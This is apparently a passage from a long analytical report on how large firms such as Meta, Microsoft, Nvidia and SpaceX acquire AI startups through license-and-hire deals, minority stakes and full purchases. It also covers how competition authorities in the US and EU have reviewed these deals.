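Investors and founders have more leverage. The large firm may want investors to waive any claims over the hiring, as Microsoft did with Inflection, and can pay them to do so. Founders can refuse to join the large firm unless it treats their investors well. An ordinary employee whom the large firm does not want to hire has neither kind of leverage. Character.AI's employees did well because the people arranging the deal chose to include them, which a license-and-hire deal does not require.

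Supporters of these deals argue that they return money to investors quickly, let skilled people move to projects where they can do more, and leave behind a company with cash and a working product. Sisco notes that many in Silicon Valley see them as an efficient way to bring in expertise. The speed also has some value for venture funds, which have been short of cash to return to their own investors.

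The Character.AI deal is good evidence for the first part of this defence. Shareholders received far more than the last funding round had implied, while the company was struggling to raise money, and employees might have received nothing if it had failed. The claim about the remaining company is weaker. Character.AI kept operating for more than two years but never covered its costs, and Windsurf needed a buyer within days. A licence fee can pay for a period of independence, but the company also needs a business that can support itself and people able to run it.

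These deals make an offer of shares harder to value for someone deciding whether to join a startup. The traditional risk was that the company might fail, leaving everyone's shares worth little. Now the founders may also leave with large payments while the remaining employees depend on the directors or a second buyer for any payout. A candidate could ask whether the contract treats such a deal as a sale, but few have enough bargaining power to change the terms.

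Candidates who trust shares less may ask for higher salaries instead. Startups offer shares partly because they cannot match the pay at large technology firms, and higher salaries would use up their funds sooner. Some people explain license-and-hire deals by startups' shortage of funds, but the deals could add to that shortage if they make employees more sceptical of shares.

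## Minority stakes: Meta in Scale AI, and cloud companies in AI developers

A large firm can get much of the benefit of acquiring a startup by buying a minority stake. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and hired its founder and chief executive. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had earlier invested more than $20 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic, which spent much of it renting the investors' computers. The Scale deal resembled a sale because shareholders received cash and the founder left, while the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic worked more like venture funding.

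### What Meta got for $14.3 billion

Scale, which Alexandr Wang co-founded in 2016, pays people to label and write the examples that AI models learn from. The early work was simple, such as tagging images, but newer models need harder examples, so Scale also recruited contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees. A single example could cost as much as $100, according to Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Reuters report. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Meta were all customers.

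Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed in April 2025, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted Wang for a new team working on "superintelligence". Fortune (2025) called the deal "the world's most expensive acqui-hire". Wang took a small group of colleagues with him, and Scale's strategy chief, Jason Droege, became interim chief executive.

Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that Meta paid cash for non-voting shares. Meta also agreed to buy more services from Scale, an important supplier, and, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, received priority access to its data operations. Meta got Scale's founder and almost half of any future gains without gaining formal control or having to take on the rest of Scale's staff.

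Wang stayed on Scale's board, which gives Meta a closer link to the company than its non-voting shares alone provide. A director sees the company's plans and results, but owes duties to the company and normally has to keep its information confidential. By December 2026, Wang was Scale's chairman as well as Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026).

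### Cash for shareholders of a company that did not need it

Meta paid more for 49 per cent of Scale than the $13.8 billion at which investors had valued the whole company in 2024. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, said Scale would distribute proceeds from the investment. If Scale paid out all the money, a 1 per cent owner would have received about $143 million and kept roughly half a per cent of the company. The actual payout may have been smaller, since Built In's *Meta Investment Puts AI Company Scale’s Valuation at $29B* also lists product development and work with customers among the planned uses.

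These payments are the best evidence that Scale was not short of money. A startup that is running out of money keeps new cash to pay its bills, but Scale gave at least some of it to investors and current and former employees. Scale also had $870 million of revenue in 2024, and Google, its largest customer, planned to increase its spending from about $150 million to $200 million in 2025. These figures don't show whether Scale was profitable, but no account of the deal describes a failed funding round or a search for a rescuer.

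The shareholders may still have had reasons to sell. Google had been looking for additional suppliers for more than a year, and OpenAI had decided that it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could offer. If the shareholders expected growth to slow, an offer at twice the last valuation would have been attractive even though Scale had plenty of cash.

### Why rival developers left

Within days of the deal, several of Meta's competitors were moving their work away from Scale AI. The table combines the Reuters report with *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025).

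| Customer | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Largest customer, already adding other suppliers | Planned to leave all its key contracts |
| OpenAI | Much smaller customer, had cut back months earlier | Phased out its remaining work |
| Microsoft | Customer | Began to back away |
| xAI | Customer | Looked for a way to leave |

OpenAI's departure is weak evidence that the deal drove customers away. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, first said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but a spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI was ending the relationship and had started to do so before Meta invested. Google's reaction is stronger evidence, because Google had wanted more suppliers but decided to leave Scale altogether only when Meta bought in. VnExpress, citing Business Insider, reports that some contractors immediately found their lists of available projects empty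 and that work for xAI had stopped.

Scale's customers were worried that Meta could learn what Scale knew about them. To order training data, a developer often shows Scale its own data and unreleased products, and the order itself can reveal which abilities the developer is trying to improve. Google did not want that information to reach Meta. Scale said it was committed to protecting customer data, and no public evidence shows that Meta saw any of it. But customers may still prefer to leave a supplier if they cannot check how it handles their information.

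A customer that owns part of a supplier may also want the supplier to treat other customers badly. Suppose Scale would have earned a 20 per cent profit on Google's planned $200 million of orders. Turning Google away would lose Scale $40 million, and Meta's 49 per cent share of that loss would be $19.6 million. Meta would gain overall if the delay to Google's models was worth more than that to Meta. Harming a rival this way is cheaper for Meta than if it owned all of Scale and bore the full $40 million, provided that it can influence Scale's decisions. Its shares give it no formal power over them, although Wang's seat on the board might give it some influence.

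Google and the others could buy elsewhere. The head of Labelbox, a competitor of Scale, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue from Scale's former customers, and the head of Handshake, another competitor, said demand had tripled overnight. Both had an interest in exaggerating the trend, but Google was already negotiating with several suppliers in the week of the deal. Scale was probably hurt more than the developers were when it stopped being a neutral supplier.

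No competition authority is known to have reviewed the deal. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* notes that the deal's structure could avoid the scrutiny that a full purchase would have brought, at a time when the FTC was pursuing Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The use of non-voting shares matters because US rules on reporting deals in advance apply mainly to voting shares.

### Scale after the deal

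A month after the deal, Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14 per cent of its workforce, and stopped working with 500 of its thousands of contractors, according to OODA Loop. Droege blamed the company's own hiring, writing in a memo quoted by GovTech that Scale had expanded its generative AI business too quickly and created "too many layers". Scale said it was well funded and planned to hire more people to serve businesses and governments. Droege's explanation is plausible, but losing Google's orders would also have left Scale with too many staff in the same part of the business.

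Scale has since moved away from the data work that made it valuable to AI developers. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's AI applications business is on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. In December 2026, Scale cut dozens more jobs from the team that serves the leading AI laboratories, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026).

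Scale still had about 1,300 full-time employees in mid-2026, compared with roughly 1,400 before the first layoffs, and was aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue for the year. Faisal still lists Google and OpenAI among the laboratories that Scale's data team serves, so the break with them may not have been complete. Scale's value is less certain. Briefly's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* cites a Business Insider report that some investors had marked down their holdings sharply, and no later deal has confirmed the $29 billion valuation that Meta's price implied.

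### How FTC staff studied the cloud partnerships

Meta was a customer of Scale AI when it bought part of the company. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, by contrast, invested in their own customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which need the cloud companies' computing power. The cloud companies also build AI models that compete with those of the two developers.

In January 2024, the FTC ordered the five companies to hand over their contracts, their internal analyses of the deals and documents about competition. It acted under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Staff reviewed material the companies supplied up to September 2024, as well as later public information, and the agency published the results in January 2025 as *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

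The staff had access to documents outsiders cannot see, but they studied only three partnerships and did not question competitors or customers. They also had to protect commercial secrets, so many findings refer to "at least one" company without naming it. They said they had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally.

The table gives the publicly reported amounts that the staff collected.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
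|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

### Investment that returns as cloud revenue

Much of the money returns to the investor as spending on its cloud. Amazon initially invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Amazon therefore recovers its cash as revenue and keeps its shares, although it has to pay for the chips and electricity. Anthropic in effect pays for computing with equity. Google's agreement called for Anthropic to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested.

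If a startup fails, a venture fund loses its money, but a cloud company still has the data centres it built for the startup. One cloud company wrote internally that it could rent these data centres to others or use them itself. A cloud company can therefore back a developer that a fund would consider too risky. Staff found that several of the cloud companies treated their investments and cloud contracts as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that different teams negotiated the two. One cloud company listed the developer's spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

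The investors also obtained rights that an ordinary shareholder would not have:

- **Revenue and profit.** The partnerships gave cloud companies a share of revenue from the developers' models, in some cases including what the developers sold directly. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits reportedly had a cap of $92 billion.
- **Consultation.** At least one developer had to give its investor advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic.
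- **Exclusivity and equal treatment.** Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model itself before offering it on the investor's cloud.
- **Technology and information.** Investors could use some of the developers' models and research methods. At least one saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

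Such rights can be extensive. In November 2023, while OpenAI's board was removing Sam Altman, Satya Nadella said that Microsoft could continue OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". A firm with those rights has less need to buy the startup. Some of the companies' documents still mentioned a full takeover by the cloud partner as a possibility, while others were less favorable to the idea.

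The documents also contain mixed evidence on whether a stake replaces the investor's own research. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to pay for its own generative AI as well as its partner's, so the investment may have ended a competing effort. Another cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough to compete.

### The harms that staff considered possible

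Staff warned that a cloud company might reserve scarce computing power for its partner. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. That shortage could have occurred without any partnership, but a company with a stake in one developer has more reason to put that developer first. Staff also asked whether the partnerships would concentrate skilled engineers in a few firms.

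The developers themselves might find it hard to leave their cloud provider. They have contractual commitments, and they have to adapt their software to a particular cloud and sometimes to chips that only one company offers. OpenAI's public code suggests that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their first agreement. Scale's customers, by contrast, could quickly move their orders to another data supplier.

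Like Scale's customers, staff were also concerned about how shared information might be used. A cloud company could use a developer's sales figures or technical methods to improve a competing product. One of the five companies described a risk that a cloud company would "clone" its partner's research.

The FTC's two Republican commissioners voted to publish the study but objected to the part about possible harms. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry, and advised readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism". The staff had already written that the effect on competition was beyond the study's scope. Ferguson agreed, however, that the FTC should prevent large technology firms from controlling AI developers to protect themselves from competition.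 He became the agency's chairman a few days later. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the study's significance as uncertain under the new administration.

The CMA also opened inquiries into both of the Anthropic partnerships in 2024 and closed them.

### Whether the money kept competitors alive

The companies argue that developers need more computing power than they could otherwise afford. On this view, a stake preserves a competitor that would otherwise have to sell itself or give up. At least one of the five wrote in internal documents that only a few firms could go beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way to stay ahead. The developers received discounts, some much larger than cloud companies advertise, technical help, and access to the investors' business customers.

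The FTC staff's evidence supports part of this defence. Cloud companies were by far the largest source of funding and computing for OpenAI and Anthropic, though not the only one. The timing of the deals supports it less, because although venture funding as a whole was low in 2023, FTC staff noted that investment in generative AI was rising sharply. That year, Microsoft extended its partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google made large commitments to Anthropic. If the developers did have few other choices, they may also have had to accept restrictions they would otherwise have refused.

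Both developers later raised far more than these investors had given them. Anthropic's stock market listing alone brought in nearly eight times the $10.55 billion that Amazon and Google had invested by January 2025. This is good evidence that the stakes did not prevent Anthropic from becoming a large independent company, but weaker evidence that it needed the cloud companies' early money, because other investors might have provided it on different terms.

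The developers still took corporate money in later rounds. OpenAI's $122 billion round in early 2026 counts as venture funding, but at least one corporation must have taken part, because the round was larger than all the US rounds without a corporate investor in the first half of that year combined.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also the two most successful cases. Microsoft owned shares in Inflection and Adept too, and both companies gave up their original plans in 2024, when their founders left for large technology firms. A large firm's investment can pay for a developer's next model, but it does not commit the investor to funding the one after that or stop it from hiring the team instead.

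## Full purchases: Nvidia and Run:ai, SpaceX and Cursor

A large firm that buys a whole startup gets its product, customers and contracts as well as its team, but may have to wait for competition authorities to clear the purchase. In 2024 Nvidia waited about eight months to complete its purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company too small for automatic review in the EU. The purchase led to a court case over whether the EU can review sales of startups with little revenue. SpaceX bought Cursor, the coding assistant, for $60 billion in August 2026, two months after announcing that it would go ahead. Cursor had raised billions of dollars, so its sale is a useful test of the funding explanation.

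### Software that gets more work from each chip

AI developers train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the main supplier. A company that owns hundreds of these chips rarely keeps them all busy, because one team may have reserved chips it is not using while another waits. Run:ai, founded in 2018, sold orchestration software, which divides a company's GPUs among its computing jobs.

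Run:ai's software made Nvidia's chips more useful, but it could also reduce the number that customers needed to buy. For example, a customer with 1,000 GPUs that are busy half the time could do the same work with about 667 if better scheduling kept them busy three-quarters of the time.

Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai in April 2024 for a reported $700 million, according to Silicon Republic's *Nvidia to make Run:ai open source following acquisition* (2025). Run:ai had negligible revenue, so it depended on investors for cash. But the price was high for a company with so little revenue, and is not a sign that the owners were selling because they had no alternative.

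### How Italy brought the deal to Brussels

Run:ai's turnover was below both the EU's notification thresholds and Italy's. The European Commission could still review the purchase under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets a member state refer a smaller merger to it. To qualify, the merger must affect trade between member states and threaten to significantly affect competition in the state that refers it.

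The Commission had been encouraging countries to refer deals to it even when they had no power to review those deals themselves. Such referrals let it review the purchase of Grail, which develops cancer tests, by Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could neither encourage nor accept such referrals, as Silicon UK's *Nvidia Sues EU For Investigating Run:ai Acquisition* explains. Because of the judgment, seven countries withdrew their requests for a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

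Italy's competition authority can require companies to notify a deal below its thresholds if it finds that the deal may pose concrete risks to competition and certain other conditions are met. It did so for Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, then asked the Commission to take over the case. The dates come mainly from EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*, which reprints the Commission's announcement.

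| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Nvidia agrees to buy Run:ai |
| 3 September | The Court of Justice gives its Illumina judgment |
| 30 September | Italy asks the Commission to review the purchase |
| 31 October | The Commission accepts |
| 15 November | Nvidia notifies the Commission |
| 20 December | The Commission clears the purchase |
| Late December | Nvidia completes it |

This was the first Article 22 referral the Commission had accepted since the Illumina judgment, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*. Lawyers had expected the Commission to try this route. Taylor Wessing's *The European Commission and Art 22 referrals* notes that several countries, including Italy and Ireland, had already given their authorities power to review deals below their thresholds. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral* suggests that the judgment may therefore have weakened the Commission's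 policy less than many assumed.

### Could Nvidia make competing products work badly?

Nvidia and Run:ai did not compete with each other, so the Commission looked at how their products worked together. Orchestration software is useful only if it is compatible with a customer's chips. After the purchase, Nvidia might have made its GPUs work badly with competing orchestration software, or made Run:ai's software work badly with other companies' GPUs.

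Nvidia probably held a dominant position in GPUs for data centres worldwide, so the first possibility was serious. But the Commission found that widely used tools already made Nvidia's chips compatible with other orchestration software, and that Nvidia could not disrupt this compatibility and was unlikely to gain by trying. Run:ai's competitors confirmed that these tools were available. Their evidence is persuasive because a loss of compatibility would have harmed them.

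The second possibility mattered less because Run:ai did not have a significant market share. Customers could choose similar software from other suppliers or write their own. The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, had warned in *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia's Planned Acquisition of Run:ai* that Nvidia could tie Run:ai's software to its own chips and deny it to competitors such as AMD, Intel and Google. But the software had supported only Nvidia's GPUs before the purchase, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments*. Competitors therefore had no support to lose, although an independent Run:ai might have added support for their chips later.

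Another worry was that Nvidia might be making a killer acquisition, which means buying a possible rival to stop its project. Run:ai did not make chips, but its software could reduce demand for them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia/Run:ai acquisition* asks whether Nvidia wanted to add a useful technology to its products or get rid of it so that customers would need more hardware.

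Nvidia's next step fits the first motive better. ITPro's *Run.ai software will be made open source in wake of Nvidia acquisition* reports that when the purchase closed, Run:ai announced that Nvidia planned to make the software open source so that it could also work with other companies' hardware. A firm that wanted to bury the technology would have little reason to give it away. But the plan was voluntary, and Nvidia could still decide how much effort to put into supporting its competitors' chips.

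### Nvidia's challenge in court

Three weeks after the Commission approved the deal, Nvidia asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the Commission's decision to accept Italy's referral. Nvidia already owned Run:ai, so a victory would mainly help with its future purchases of small companies.

In *Case T-15/25* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), Nvidia argues that the referral breached the Illumina judgment because Italy had relied on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". It also argues that Italy made its request too late. The purchase had been public since April, so the second argument may depend on when the time limit began to run.

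The first argument has wider consequences. The Illumina judgment concerned countries with no power to review a deal, whereas Italy had that power and used it. This difference favours the Commission. Nvidia's best reply is that if an authority can call in almost any deal, companies cannot tell in advance which deals it will review. Fixed thresholds exist partly to prevent that uncertainty.

*Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in* (Boyce, 2026) reports that judges at a March 2026 hearing asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts. The question is awkward for Nvidia because much of its complaint concerns Italian law. *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* (Boyce and Crofts, 2025) reports that eight EU countries and Norway had permission to support the Commission, and that Chamber of Progress, a US technology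 lobby group, had permission to support Nvidia. The court had not ruled by June 2026, and no later judgment is known.

By then, nine EU countries had call-in powers and another 12 were due to get them, according to Geoffrey Gray of the Irish competition authority in Boyce (2026), *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*. If the Commission lost, he said, several national authorities might have to review the same deal at different times. A company might then prefer a single review in Brussels, though it would rather have no review at all.

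Authorities have used the powers sparingly so far. Gray said that nearly every country except Italy had called in only one merger. Ireland was also raising its ordinary thresholds, which he expected to cut the roughly 100 mergers it reviewed each year by about half. He called the combination of call-in powers and higher thresholds "pro-business", because companies would no longer have to report many harmless deals. However, companies with deals below the thresholds can be less sure of avoiding review.

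A call-in power would help an authority review a license-and-hire deal that was too small to meet its thresholds. The authority would still have to show that hiring a team and licensing its technology amounted to a merger. The Commission and the German authority both concluded that the Inflection deal did, so the size of such deals may be the greater obstacle to reviewing them in Europe.

### What the Commission has said about acqui-hires

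The Commission is encouraging member states to refer acqui-hires that fall below the thresholds, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector*. Since the Illumina judgment, only member states that can review a deal under their own laws can refer it. If Nvidia wins its case, a call-in power may no longer be enough for a referral.

On 7 December 2026 the Commission adopted new merger guidelines, which apply to deals notified from January 2027. They include its first guidance on killer acquisitions and create an "Innovation Shield", meant to reassure startups and their investors that the Commission will not object to harmless mergers involving research projects or innovative young companies. *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (EUbusiness, 2026) lists no specific rule on acqui-hires among the main changes.

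The European Commission's draft merger guidelines, published in April, extended scrutiny to labour markets and to minority stakes that do not give control, according to Crowell & Moring's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* (2026). An authority that considers labour markets could ask whether a deal leaves too few employers competing for specialised engineers, as well as whether it removes a product. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) says the draft also aimed to tighten the rules for purchases by dominant companies.

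Guidelines explain how the Commission will assess a merger it has the power to review. They cannot change the thresholds or make a recruitment deal count as a merger. A large firm that hires a startup's team could therefore still avoid review by the Commission if no country can refer the deal.

### SpaceX's option to buy Cursor

Cursor's owner, Anysphere, attracted investors easily. It had reportedly raised $3.38 billion since 2022, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B*. Its backers included Nvidia, OpenAI's startup fund, and the venture firms Thrive and Andreessen Horowitz. In 2025, when it was valued at $9 billion, Anysphere had turned down OpenAI.

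In April 2026, SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI, obtained an option to buy Cursor. SpaceX said it could either buy the company or pay $10 billion to "work together", according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). The two companies also partnered to speed up training of Cursor's models.

SpaceX announced on 16 June that it would use the option, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). It had listed on the stock market days before, at $135 a share. It paid for Cursor entirely in shares, and the purchase closed on 14 August. MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* reports that Cursor's shareholders received about 389.3 million SpaceX shares. If those shares made up the whole $60 billion price, SpaceX issued them at about $154 each.

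The option suited SpaceX because it could wait until its own shares were trading before committing to the purchase. Cursor accepted some uncertainty, but the alternative payment of $10 billion was about three times what it had ever raised from investors. Cursor may have had to spend part of that money on the joint work. Even so, a startup with that alternative was not selling to avoid running out of cash.

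### What SpaceX offered that investors could not

Cursor said that joining SpaceX would give it access to what it called the world's largest fleet of GPUs, which it planned to use to develop and run more powerful models. SpaceX already had the chips, whereas investors could give Cursor money to rent computing power but could not guarantee that a cloud company would have enough chips available.

The cost of training also helps explain why a well-funded company might want such a partner. Anthropic is estimated to have spent more on training in 2025 alone than Cursor had raised in total. Cursor could sell a coding assistant without matching that budget, but it competed with Anthropic and OpenAI, which developed their own models, and it would have needed much more computing power to catch up with them.

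Cursor could probably have raised more money. If investors had valued it at only half of SpaceX's price, it could have sold a tenth of its shares for $3 billion. It also did not have to sell the whole company to get help with computing, since the April partnership was already meant to speed up its training. But ownership made that help more secure, because SpaceX would have a stronger reason to keep supplying chips to a subsidiary than to an outside customer.

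The purchase also gave Cursor's shareholders an exit. A new funding round would have paid for more computing but left most of their wealth in a private company. SpaceX gave them publicly traded shares, although the value of those shares would depend on how the rest of SpaceX performed. The price was almost 18 times the total investors had put in, which may be enough to explain why the founders were willing to sell in 2026 after refusing OpenAI a year earlier.

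SpaceX wanted Cursor's customers as well as its engineers. It cited the product's wide "distribution to expert software engineers", and WTOP describes Cursor's users as a new customer base for SpaceX. A license-and-hire deal would not have transferred those customers, just as Google's deal with Windsurf did not transfer Windsurf's. SpaceX therefore had a commercial reason to buy the whole company, even though this meant waiting for approval.

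Cursor's sale suggests that even a startup with plenty of investors may find it easier to get computing power from a large firm than to rent it with venture money. The sale is poor evidence that startups sell because venture money is scarce.

### How long the buyers waited

Full purchases took longer to close than license-and-hire deals, but the time varied widely. The table includes Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. That deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

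| Deal | Form | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Run:ai | Full purchase | About eight months from agreement to completion |
| SpaceX and Cursor | Full purchase | 59 days from SpaceX's decision to buy, or about four months from the option |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | Full purchase | Four to ten months expected from the announcement |
| Microsoft and Inflection | License-and-hire | 18 days from the letter of intent to the announcement |
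| Google and Windsurf | License-and-hire | Announced on the day that OpenAI's exclusivity was confirmed to have ended |

A cheaper purchase can take longer to complete. SpaceX was still completing regulatory procedures for its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 13 August, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026), and took over the company the next day. Nvidia needed much longer to buy Run:ai for about a hundredth of the price, partly because Nvidia probably dominated a market closely connected to Run:ai's.

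The Commission's formal review of Run:ai took 25 working days, the normal limit for a first-stage investigation. Most of the delay came earlier, as more than five months passed between the agreement and Italy's request, and the Commission then took another month to accept the case. A company that falls below every threshold may find it hard to plan for such a delay, because it does not know at signing whether any authority will intervene.

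Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may face a more difficult review. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control over an important channel for distributing AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to work with other cloud and chip companies (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*). As with Run:ai, the concern is that Nvidia could use a product that works alongside its chips to disadvantage competitors.

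While a startup waits for a purchase to close, it has to keep paying its staff, and its best engineers may accept other jobs. Eight months is almost half of the 18 months that startups often plan for between funding rounds. A company with six months of cash left could not wait that long unless the buyer lent it money or paid for a partnership in the meantime, as SpaceX offered to do. A shortage of funds can therefore make a license-and-hire deal more attractive, even to a startup that could have found a buyer for the whole company.

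The risk of an outright ban is much smaller. Over the past ten years the Commission approved more than 99 per cent of the mergers it reviewed, 95 per cent of them without conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026). These figures exclude deals that companies never attempted, or restructured to avoid a review. A firm such as Google, which had recently lost two monopoly cases in the United States, could reasonably expect more resistance than the average buyer.

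## Nvidia and Groq, and whether US merger law reaches such deals

On 24 December 2025, Nvidia licensed chip technology from Groq, a Californian startup, and hired its founder and other senior staff. It is the largest known license-and-hire deal, at about 24 times the price Nvidia had reportedly paid for Run:ai. Nvidia did not buy Groq, and the deal apparently went ahead without a merger review. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid one.

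### What Nvidia paid for

Groq announced that Jonathan Ross, its founder and chief executive, and Sunny Madra, its president, would join Nvidia with other members of the team. Simon Edwards became chief executive of the remaining company, which kept GroqCloud, a service that runs AI models for customers on Groq's chips. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that the licence is non-exclusive and that Nvidia bought no shares, customer contracts or existing products. Neither company's account gives the number of employees who moved.

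Early reports put the price at $20 billion, a figure from CNBC, but Nvidia's accounts show $17 billion, of which it paid $13 billion at closing and owed $4 billion within a year. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* suggests that the larger figure may include the hiring arrangements, but nobody has confirmed this. It would fit normal accounting, because companies usually treat pay that depends on staying in a job as an employment cost rather than part of the purchase price. If Nvidia promised the recruits about $3 billion in shares to be earned over several years, both figures could be right.

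In its accounts, Nvidia valued the technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate, and recorded another $14.4 billion as goodwill. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that a buyer cannot assign to separate items such as patents or equipment. It made up about 85 per cent of the price, and Nvidia attributed it mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology.

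US accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it acquires a business rather than a collection of assets. By recording goodwill, Nvidia treated the deal as the acquisition of a business. It also described the goodwill as tax deductible, which is usual after a purchase of assets but not after a purchase of shares. Merger law has its own definitions, so the accounting treatment is not decisive, but it makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that it only took a licence and recruited some engineers.

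### How Groq's chips competed with Nvidia's

Developers need chips to train a model and then to run it for users, a step called inference. Nvidia's GPUs can do both, while Groq designed its chip, the language processing unit (LPU), only for inference.

A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which can take longer than the calculations. A GPU keeps most of this data in separate memory chips, while an LPU keeps it in SRAM, faster memory built into the processor. SRAM takes up a lot of space, so each chip can hold only a little. Nvidia's first LPU has 500 megabytes, according to CBINEWS's *推理芯片初创公司Groq融资6.5亿美元，加速云平台扩张* (2026). A 70-gigabyte model would need at least 140 such chips.

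In a March letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argue that Groq threatened Nvidia (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They put Nvidia's share of high-end data centre GPUs at about 90 per cent and describe inference as the more competitive part of the market. They also cite claims by Groq and one of its investors, who both had an interest in promoting Groq's chips. Groq said the chips are up to ten times as energy-efficient as GPUs, and the investor said customers found them much faster and cheaper than Nvidia's products.

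OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence. It was reportedly considering Groq's chips for some inference work, but its talks with Groq ended after Nvidia's deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. It might have bought most of that from Nvidia anyway, but a large customer had at least been considering Groq as an alternative.

Nvidia announced a processor based on Groq's design less than three months after the deal, so it did not shelve the technology. Siegel Singh (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, warns that threatened incumbents often make "killer acquisitions", buying rivals and quickly shelving their inventions. Any harm from the Nvidia deal would instead have to come from the loss of an independent supplier, which might have sold the technology more cheaply or improved it in ways that hurt Nvidia's other products.

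### Groq's funding before and after the deal

Groq had no trouble finding investors, raising $750 million at a valuation of $6.9 billion in September 2025. Three months later, Nvidia did not acquire Groq's shares, cloud service or existing products, but it still paid about two and a half times that valuation, a price that a startup about to run out of money could not have expected.

Groq may still have doubted that it could keep up with Nvidia. Nvidia's stock-based pay for research and development staff cost $4.7 billion in its last financial year, more than six times what Groq raised in September. A chip company also has to pay for manufacturing before it can sell anything. But nearly every Nvidia competitor faces a similar gap, and Groq's investors knew about it when they invested.

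Investors also funded what remained of Groq. In June 2026, Groq confirmed that it was raising $650 million to rebuild itself as a cloud provider (Dina, 2026, *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*). In August it closed a $350 million round at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half its valuation before the deal (Dina, 2026, *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation*). It is unclear whether the $350 million was in addition to the $650 million. PYMNTS's *Groq Raises $350 Million to Fund AI Inference Goals* (2026) reports that Nvidia planned to take part in the August round.

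Groq used to offer customers an alternative to Nvidia's chips, but the new Groq competes less directly with Nvidia and plans to be one of its customers. It has 13 data centres and wants to reach 200 megawatts of inference capacity by 2027, a fifteenth of what OpenAI agreed to buy from Nvidia. Groq expects some of the new capacity to come from Nvidia's LPU systems, according to CBINEWS.

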